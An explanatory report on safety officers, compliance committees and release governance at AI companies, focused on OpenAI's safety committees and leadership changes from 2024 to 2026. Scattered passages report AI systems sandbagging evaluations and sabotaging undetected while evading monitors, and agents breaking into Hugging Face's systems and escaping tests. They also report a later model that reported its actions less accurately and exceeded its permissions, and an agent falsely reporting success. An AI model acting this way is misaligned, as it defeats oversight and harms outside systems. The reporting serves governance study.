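# Chief safety officers and internal compliance committees at AI and robotics companies

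## What safety officers and compliance committees do, and what powers they can hold

A chief safety officer is the senior executive accountable for whether a company's systems are safe to test, release and operate. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), self-driving cars or robots give the job various titles, and often divide it between an executive and one or more compliance committees. A compliance committee is a standing group that checks whether staff follow the company's safety rules or approves decisions under those rules. Much of the thinking about how to set up these positions and committees comes from banks, hospitals and transit agencies, which have similar ones.

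Safety work needs someone outside the product team, the staff who build, launch and sell a system, because the company judges that team by the system's success. A product manager who postpones a launch by two months loses two months of sales and gets little credit for an accident that did not happen. How far a safety officer can correct for this depends more on the officer's powers than on the title. It also depends on the reporting line, meaning the superiors who set the officer's work and pay and decide whether the officer keeps the job.

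Some of these arrangements at AI developers are public. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards different model capabilities require and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%, although a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. Because the scores measure public promises, a developer could score poorly despite having a capable safety officer it has never written about, or score well for describing one whom nobody consults.

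### Officers with overlapping jobs

A chief compliance officer is responsible for making sure the company follows the law and its own written commitments. This usually requires the same things as safety, but not always. A household robot that meets every regulation in force but can grip hard enough to break a child's finger is a problem for the chief safety officer. If a chatbot's developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the compliance officer has to address that even if the chatbot is harmless.

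The chief risk officer oversees the company's whole process for finding and limiting risks, including lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Harm to the public may be a small part of the job. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that risk teams at large technology companies dealt mostly with business risks, and that medium-sized research labs usually had no risk team. A chief information security officer protects the company's computers, data and trained models from intruders. This matters for safety because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, but a model that is secure against theft can still give customers dangerous answers.

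Heads of responsible AI have the least settled role. They typically write policies on fairness, privacy and acceptable use, and some also review products. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft a score of only 25% for its Chief Responsible AI Officer because its framework did not clearly define the officer's responsibilities.

Some developers give safety duties to people who already have another job. At Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. At Amazon, a test result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Any resulting delay would affect the senior vice president's own model. Schuett also notes that when teams share safety work, two of them may each assume that the other has a risk covered.

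In November 2023, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) issued voluntary guidance that covers what a compliance officer should not do. Under the guidance, the officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial departments, and should not be responsible for delivering care or billing for it. Wherever possible, compliance should be the officer's only job. An AI company that followed this advice would keep the role separate from its general counsel, whose job is to defend the company, and from anyone responsible for meeting a launch date.

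### Directors, managers and advisers

A board committee consists of company directors, who oversee and can replace the chief executive. A management committee consists of employees, who answer to the chief executive. An advisory board, usually made up of outsiders, gives opinions that the company is free to ignore.

A committee's name is a poor guide to whether its members are directors or employees. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its general counsel, its head of technology risk and the two executives in charge of responsible AI. All four work for the company, so the board is a management committee. Stelling and colleagues found no other dedicated management committee for risk among the twelve developers. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. The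 difference matters in a dispute with the chief executive, who can overrule employees but not directors.

A committee can also strengthen an officer. Under the HHS OIG guidance, the compliance officer chairs the compliance committee. According to the law firm Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the committee's purpose used to be only "advising" the officer, but now includes helping the officer implement, run and monitor the compliance programme.

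Several AI companies have set up ethics boards, which range from panels that offer occasional advice to bodies that work much like a court. The founders have to decide the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, voting rules and resources. A board may advise the leadership on strategy, review individual releases or interpret the company's ethical principles. It may also choose directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can through a special class of shares.

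An ethics board made up of employees quickly learns what the company is doing, but managers can dissolve it or dismiss its members. A board that is a separate legal entity is harder to remove and can bind the company by contract, though it sees mostly what the company chooses to show it. If the company breaks that contract, it will typically have to pay compensation rather than do what it promised. Rights written into the company's shares or charter are easier to enforce. Advance funding can also protect a board. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram, draws on a trust that Meta funds several years ahead, so Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next year's budget.

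Existing ethics boards have between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases but takes longer to agree, and it may fail to object in time if its rules require a large majority or high attendance. Members also need to know that the company cannot remove them for an opinion it dislikes. A poor choice of members can end a board before it starts work. In 2019, Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council about a week after announcing it, following protests over two appointments. Members of a board with no binding power can still publicize their objections and resign, as most members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, did in 2022.

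### Ordinary duties

Much of a safety officer's work comes before there is anything to release. The officer sets release criteria, which state the tests a system must pass and the safeguards it needs if the results are worrying. Once the product team has a working system, the officer reviews the test scores. The officer also has the harder job of judging whether the testers tried hard enough to make the system misbehave, and whether they tested the version that customers will get. Some companies have staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

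Someone then decides whether to approve the launch. AI developers describe this stage comparatively well. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve frameworks at 50% or higher for their protocols on whether to proceed.

After launch, the officer investigates incidents and recommends or orders a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal. The chip maker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills to rehearse its emergency plans. Staff complaints also reveal problems, often before an incident does. HHS OIG expects a compliance officer to investigate concerns independently and to set up ways for staff to report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. G42 and Anthropic both promise a channel for anonymous reports. Complaints about the safety officer need to go to someone else, and a director is the obvious choice.

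The last of the regular duties is reporting to the board. Under the health care guidance, the compliance officer reports on the organisation's risks, what the officer is doing about them and what the programme still needs, so the officer can tell directors about a shortage of staff. At G42, the results of capability tests go to the governance board and executive leadership at least every six months, but the people who receive them are managers.

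### What separates a strong post from a weak one

Safety officers need access to information before they can use any other power. HHS OIG says the compliance officer should have authority to review all relevant documents and data, and to interview people. At an AI company, the equivalent authority would cover raw test results, incident logs, training plans and the unreleased model. Without such access, officers may not know what they are missing. Schuett cites research on risk staff who did not realise that they saw only what the people taking the risk chose to show them.

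If the safety officer has a right to be consulted, the product team must ask for the officer's opinion before it acts. This right is more useful early in a project. An objection at the design stage may add a few weeks of work, while the same objection the day before an announced launch will be much more disruptive and meet more resistance. The company can strengthen the right by requiring anyone who rejects the advice to give reasons in writing.

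Where the rules require the safety officer's signature, a launch cannot go ahead without it. A veto lets the officer stop a release unless a named superior overrules the decision. The difference matters when the officer has not finished reading the test results. An officer whose signature is required can delay the launch by not signing, but an officer with a veto has to object to stop it, perhaps on incomplete evidence. A veto that the head of the product team can overrule is in effect only advice. It is stronger if only the board can overrule it, because the chief executive then has to persuade people who do not work for them. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the frameworks who had the final decision or a veto, and found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development.

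Direct access to the board lets the officer speak to directors without the chief executive present. Otherwise, part-time directors learn about the company mainly from the managers they are supposed to oversee. HHS OIG accepts a compliance officer who reports to the board, or one who reports to the chief executive and has independent access to the board.

The officer also needs a budget large enough to hire testers and commission work that the product team would rather not pay for. A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer at will can get around a veto by appointing someone more agreeable, even where the rules allow no override. Requiring the board's consent for a dismissal prevents this. The board should also have to approve cuts to the officer's pay, since cutting a bonus can also put pressure on the officer.

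One argument against giving one person all these powers is that people blame a safety officer for accidents but seldom for delayed benefits, so an officer with an absolute veto has reason to use it too often. Delay can harm the public as well as the company, for example when the product is a self-driving car that would crash less often than human drivers do. This is a good reason to let someone overrule the officer, but it does not settle who that should be.

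### A legal definition from US public transit

American law already defines a chief safety officer for transit agencies that receive certain federal funds. The Federal Transit Administration's *Public Transportation Agency Safety Plans* (2024; 49 CFR Part 673) describes the officer as an "adequately trained individual who has responsibility for safety" and who reports directly to the agency's chief executive or equivalent. The officer may not hold other operational or maintenance posts unless the agency runs no rail service or has no more than 100 vehicles in service at peak times.

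After the first version of the rule in 2018, Henrika Buchanan, then acting head of the agency's safety office, explained the direct reporting line to transit operators by saying that the chief executive is the person who can decide on resources and personnel. An officer two levels down would have to ask an intermediary, possibly the head of operations, for money and staff.

Under the rule, an agency may let its chief executive also serve as chief safety officer, which removes the check a second person would provide. The rule does not expressly give the safety officer power to halt service or protection from dismissal. The chief executive may delegate tasks but remains ultimately accountable for safety.

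Agencies serving areas of 200,000 people or more must also have a safety committee, with equal numbers of frontline workers and managers. The committee has more power than the officer in some respects. It approves the safety plan before the board does and sets yearly targets for a programme to reduce accidents and assaults on workers. The chief executive must carry out the measures it recommends under that programme. The chief executive may reject its other recommendations, but must present a written explanation to the committee and the board. An AI company could apply the same rule to its safety officer's advice without giving up the final decision.

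### The three lines model

Companies in finance, aviation and other industries use the three lines model to divide duties between those whose work creates a risk, those who set and monitor limits on it, and auditors who check both. In Schuett's account of how an AI company could apply this, researchers and product managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks of what they build. For instance, the lead researcher on a language model might offer it only through an interface the company controls, to make misuse harder.

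Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They help the builders, for example by writing guidance on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They also challenge the builders, using figures such as the number of incidents or the share of staff with the right training. A chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process.

The third line is internal audit, a team of employees that tests whether controls work and reports to the board, not to management. If a company requires its researchers to assess a model's effects on society, the auditors would look for ways researchers could get around the requirement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers the benefits and limits of such teams at AI developers.

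In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed the model. Schuett found no high-quality study that had tested whether it reduces harm. Critics point out that companies often reward the people who take risks for profit, that the staff who should challenge those people are not independent enough or know too little, and that when several groups share responsibility, each may rely on the others. Schuett takes these objections seriously but thinks that results depend mainly on how a company applies the model, and concedes that the argument for it rests on plausibility. On that evidence, the model is more useful for finding jobs that nobody is doing than for proving that a company is safe.

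Schuett counts a compliance team as part of the second line of defense only if it has no decision-making power. A team that must itself ensure compliance belongs with the people who take the risks. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who signs off launches is a decision-maker, and somebody else has to check the officer's work. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved decisions on training and release, was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

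### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new model ready to launch. Waiting for better safeguards would cost it $50 million and would remove a 2% chance of an accident that does $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million, twice the cost of waiting, so anyone who counts everybody's losses would wait.

The company, however, would bear only a fifth of the harm, through damages and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Its own expected loss is $20 million. A manager who counts only the company's costs would launch, because $20 million is less than $50 million.

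A manager who counts only the company's share of the harm will launch when waiting would be better overall if the chance of an accident is anywhere between 1% and 5%, even if the manager is completely honest about the danger. When all the harm is counted, waiting is worthwhile above 1%, because 1% of $5 billion is $50 million, the cost of waiting. When only the company's fifth is counted, the threshold rises to 5%.

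If the safety officer can only advise, that manager makes the decision. The officer can send a memo that includes the $100 million figure, and the manager can accept every number in it and still go ahead.

If a company needs its safety officer's signature to proceed, the officer makes the decision, at least on paper. An officer who counts all the harm a project could do, including harm to people outside the company, will refuse to sign if it is too great, and the company must wait. But an officer whose pay depends on the company's profits has a reason to count only the harm to the company, as a manager might, and a chief executive who can replace the officer can find somebody who will sign.

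If the chief executive can override the safety officer's veto, the chief executive makes the final decision. If the chief executive also counts only the company's costs, the launch goes ahead as before. However, the chief executive has now seen the estimate and personally rejected it, and if this is on record, courts and customers may treat the company more harshly after an accident. Suppose the record raises the company's share of the harm from a fifth to a half. Its expected loss then rises to $50 million, the same as the cost of waiting, and with any larger share the chief executive would do better to wait. Moving the override to a board committee may not help much, because directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest and may make the same calculation.

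All of this assumes the 2% figure, which someone has to estimate. If the product team's own testers put the chance at 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $25 million, and even an officer who counts everyone's losses would let the launch proceed. An officer who has a veto but no testers has little evidence to dispute that estimate.

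## How release decisions pass through OpenAI's safety committees

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two safety committees with different powers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a management committee, studies the evidence on a new model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, oversees the executives who receive the SAG's recommendations.

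OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework, contains the rules for release decisions. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release.

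The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development.

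OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025, so a model that is good at manipulating voters could pass this process without anyone having to object. The newer document covers manipulation, but OpenAI expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release.

### From the tests to the advisory group

OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release. Before each test, it sets a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that seldom refuses dangerous requests, because attackers may find ways around the refusals, and they give it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report.

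A spokesperson told Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, that several teams shared this work in April 2025. OpenAI has since disputed a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the testers built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

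After reading a Capabilities Report, the SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or that it has not and recommend no further action. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, making Astra the first model to receive that rating.

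The SAG also decides whether the framework applies to a product when this is unclear. Such classifications can be contentious. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Obsolete pointed out that the company had also released a web research tool weeks before publishing its safety report, even though that report called the tool a frontier model.

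### What the group can recommend

If a model needs safeguards, the SAG receives a second document, the Safeguards Report. It should list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

Some of OpenAI's published evidence on Astra was reassuring. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test was based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

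However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But the SAG relies on test scores, which are harder to trust when a model can hide its abilities. Under the framework, the remedy is to find a test method that defeats the deception or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

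After receiving both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It may seek independent expert opinion. Under the framework, the group should also try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours fixing problems with a launch over cancelling it.

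The group considers how dangerous other companies' models already are. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI would itself judge, under commercial pressure, whether it had met the first.

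Altman or his designate appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so if the members disagree, the decision falls to one employee whose reappointment depends on the executive receiving the advice. OpenAI says the rotation is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. In April 2025, the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The framework does not name the other members.

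### The chief executive's decision

Altman or his designate can accept the SAG's advice, reject it or act before receiving it. OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. The SAG has no veto, and the exception that lets Altman or his designate act without its advice could apply to any launch.

Without the exception, OpenAI would have to wait for the SAG, and a chair who disliked a product could delay it indefinitely without explaining why. A deadline would have solved the same problem and weakened the SAG less. For example, the framework could have given the SAG ten days to respond to a complete set of reports before the chief executive could go ahead.

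Altman also controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including any extra work on safeguards. He therefore decides on launches and sets the safety budget while also being responsible for the company's commercial results.

The main restraint on the chief executive below board level is the written record. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have to expect staff to find out. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but does not list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will disclose.

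### How the board committee began

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, the same month it disbanded its Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. The SSC was supposed to advise the board on the company's safety. Bajwa and Sriram of Reuters reported that four directors would lead it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. According to Obsolete, five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine members were therefore Altman or people who worked for him.

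The SSC's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced that the company would tighten security, publish more about its safety work, work more with outside organisations and combine its safety rules in one framework. It would also turn the SSC into an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, was the fourth member. Altman and the employees left. OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why Altman was no longer a member.

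Management would brief the new SSC on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, which was a review of the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement does not mention any resulting change to the model or its launch, so it does not show that the committee influenced the release.

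OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that the SSC would approve the single framework it was planning. The rules published since then give the SSC a weaker role. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the SAG to the chief executive, as launch decisions do. Management presents material changes to the newer Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight" and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees risk for EU purposes. If a committee can stop a launch but does not approve the launch criteria, a dangerous model may meet all of them.

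### The attorneys general's terms

In October 2025, OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that partly closed that gap. OpenAI was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would control. Both attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court.

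Under the terms, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board but oversees safety at the company. It can require further safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the committee review decisions and demand information but leaves the power to reverse decisions with the board. It may explain why *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the committee as having the final say on new models. In practice, the chief executive first decides whether to release a model, and the committee can then block the release.

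The terms also keep the committee's chair, Kolter, off the company's board, though he may attend its meetings as an observer and see its safety material. The other members may sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. Members who serve on both hear more about the business, but may find it harder to block a launch they helped plan.

Another term requires the company's directors, on questions of safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. They therefore cannot justify counting only the company's share of the harm, as the directors in the earlier worked example might. However, a director who wants to launch can still argue that an early release serves humanity.

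### What the committee can see and stop

If the SAG found a model's safeguards inadequate and Altman released it anyway, the SSC could halt the release, but it would first have to learn of the disagreement. The framework does not require Altman to tell the SSC that he rejected the SAG's advice, or to wait for the SSC's view before launching. If OpenAI adopted the US transit agencies' rule, Altman would have to explain such a rejection to the SSC in writing, and the committee would know which launches to examine.

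The SSC currently gets most of its information from management. OpenAI has promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams, which lets staff raise problems, but those staff work for Altman. Timing is also a difficulty, because OpenAI can withdraw a model it hosts only after customers have started using it, and it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

It is hard to tell from the public record whether the SSC has ever stopped a launch. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI has slowed some of its own work, though not necessarily at the committee's request. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite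 Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 the company also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Astra's release leaves a similar gap. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had no standard for safeguards on a Critical model, and the rule for cybersecurity was to halt further development until there was one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August 7 announcement, describes a narrower pause, covering only those activities with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. By September 1, the company had specified that a Critical model's safeguards must prevent malicious users from carrying out advanced attacks and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

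Those requirements may be the standard that the framework called for. But OpenAI's three announcements about Astra do not give the date it adopted them, so outsiders cannot tell whether development continued while the rule required a halt. The announcements also do not mention the SAG or the SSC. Either committee may have pressed hard for the delays or merely accepted what management proposed.

OpenAI's critics have long complained about this obscurity. A former employee told Obsolete that the company's commitments were unclear even from the inside: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, generally welcomed the 2025 framework but objected that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI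 had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair.

Paul Christiano, a critic of the industry who helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback, has since joined the SSC. He became a director of the Foundation in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the danger seriously. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is difficult because the committee's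 proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run that rewards a model for success. This could give the SSC written evidence well before a launch decision. The Hugging Face break-in happened while agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

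The other change is the use of outside assessors. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these assessors can speak to the SSC without management present, Kolter and his colleagues will have a way to check what Altman's staff tell them.

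## OpenAI's heads of safety and who they report to, 2024 to 2026

Both of OpenAI's safety committees work from evidence that the company's own staff collect. Many of those staff belong to a group called safety systems, whose head is the closest thing OpenAI has to a chief safety officer. Three people have held the post since 2024: Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke and, since July 2026, Saachi Jain. Jain reports to a vice president who is also responsible for research, which at OpenAI includes making the models more capable.

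A reporting line matters most when people disagree. If a research manager thinks a model is ready and the safety officer wants another month of tests, the outcome may depend on which executive hears the argument and what else that executive has to deliver.

### Three teams that closed

In 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities "for quite some time" and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

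Obsolete reported that the AGI Readiness team closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how well OpenAI and the wider world were preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, had already left for the rival developer Anthropic in August, and according to Obsolete, Weng left in November.

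A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. He left the company in July.

When a company closes a team, the members may continue their work elsewhere in the company, but they lose a leader who could argue for their budget. OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders left, which suggests that it had built them around particular people. By contrast, if a US transit agency's chief safety officer resigns, federal rules require the agency to appoint another.

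### Safety moves under research

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems from Weng in 2024. He worked on training methods that reward a model for following written rules and on the dangerous-capability tests that the Preparedness Framework requires.

In July 2026, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Wired first reported the change and Heidecke's departure. Chen thanked Heidecke, but it is unclear from public accounts whether Heidecke chose to leave. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

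Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. An interim officer has a particular reason to avoid quarrels, because the executives she might need to oppose also choose who gets the permanent job. By August, OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

Glaese presumably reports to Chen, who runs research and announced the change, and Chen presumably reports to the chief executive, Sam Altman. That would put two executives between Jain and Altman, who decides on releases, whereas under the US transit rule there would be none. Either executive could settle or soften Jain's objections before Altman heard them. They could presumably also replace her, since the Preparedness Framework gives the head of safety systems no veto or protection from dismissal.

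Other safety staff left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025 and left in July 2026, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI less than a year. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left. Axios attributed the wider changes mainly to strategy, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, so the departures are weak evidence of a campaign against safety staff. But they left the company with fewer experienced people. Wired described a messy reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, just as those models were escaping from tests and attacking other companies' systems.

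### Chen's argument and the objection to it

Chen wrote in the memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Suppose researchers plan to train an agent by rewarding it whenever it reports that a task is finished. A safety researcher at the planning meeting could point out that the agent may learn to report success after failing, and the team could change the reward that afternoon. If the same person first sees the model a month before launch, they can measure how often it falsely reports success, but fixing the problem may mean repeating much of the training.

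The Hugging Face break-in also supports Chen's view. It happened during a test, and staff who knew how the test worked might have noticed that the agents could get out.

Critics reply, according to The Next Web, that safety staff who answer to a research executive are less free to disagree and find it harder to delay a launch. Chen is responsible for the progress of OpenAI's research, and Glaese for both research and safety. A two-month delay at Jain's request would put both of her superiors behind on part of their own work. They may also have to choose whether scarce computing power goes to her tests or to the next model.

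The reporting line also affects which disagreements reach Altman. If the head of safety reported to him directly, he would have to settle serious disputes between her and other executives himself. Under the current structure, Glaese or Chen can resolve a dispute first and bring him a single recommendation, so he might approve a launch without knowing that anyone had wanted to stop it. Jain could still raise the matter with the Safety and Security Committee, though the committee does not set her pay.

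Chen makes a good case for having safety staff work beside researchers, but it is a weaker case for having them report to a research executive, because a company can do the first without the second. A hospital pharmacist may spend all day on a ward correcting doctors' prescriptions and still report to the head of pharmacy. OpenAI could likewise seat its safety staff with researchers but have them report to someone outside research, who would decide on their promotions. The drawback is that researchers may share less with colleagues who report elsewhere. Banks have faced a similar choice about their risk officers, and studies have compared the results.

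### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. According to Constantin, nobody appeared to have lost their job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

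OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, where Constantin had covered the report. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

As Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not dispute that it had divided the work by subject. The two accounts differ on whether the people who do it still form a team. OpenAI's description is fair if they plan tests together and compare results, but the newspaper was closer to the truth if they work in separate groups and have little in common except a superior.

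The main safety worry is a risk that spans more than one subject. For example, a model that can't design a pathogen might be able to break into a laboratory's computers and steal a design. The cybersecurity lead could see that as a biological risk while the biology lead saw it as a cybersecurity risk, so neither might address it. Schuett warned about this kind of gap in shared safety work. According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for noticing such gaps, and she had been in the job for only a few weeks when the new arrangement began.

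Constantin also noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. The Preparedness Framework details how evidence reaches the Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders learned who managed the people producing that evidence only because OpenAI wanted to rebut a newspaper.

### A late stop in training and a cancelled launch

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, described a failure of the company's controls in an essay for The Atlantic after resigning. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a somewhat sensational Chinese account of the essay, relays his claim that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

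An agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. The account does not make clear whether the staff on duty missed the alarm, misjudged it or thought they needed permission to act. If they needed permission, a shorter reporting line would have helped, but a standing right to stop a run first and explain afterwards would have helped more. Some car makers give assembly-line workers a similar right. At an AI developer, a false alarm would usually waste some hours of computing time.

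In the second case, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it did only what it had permission to do and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

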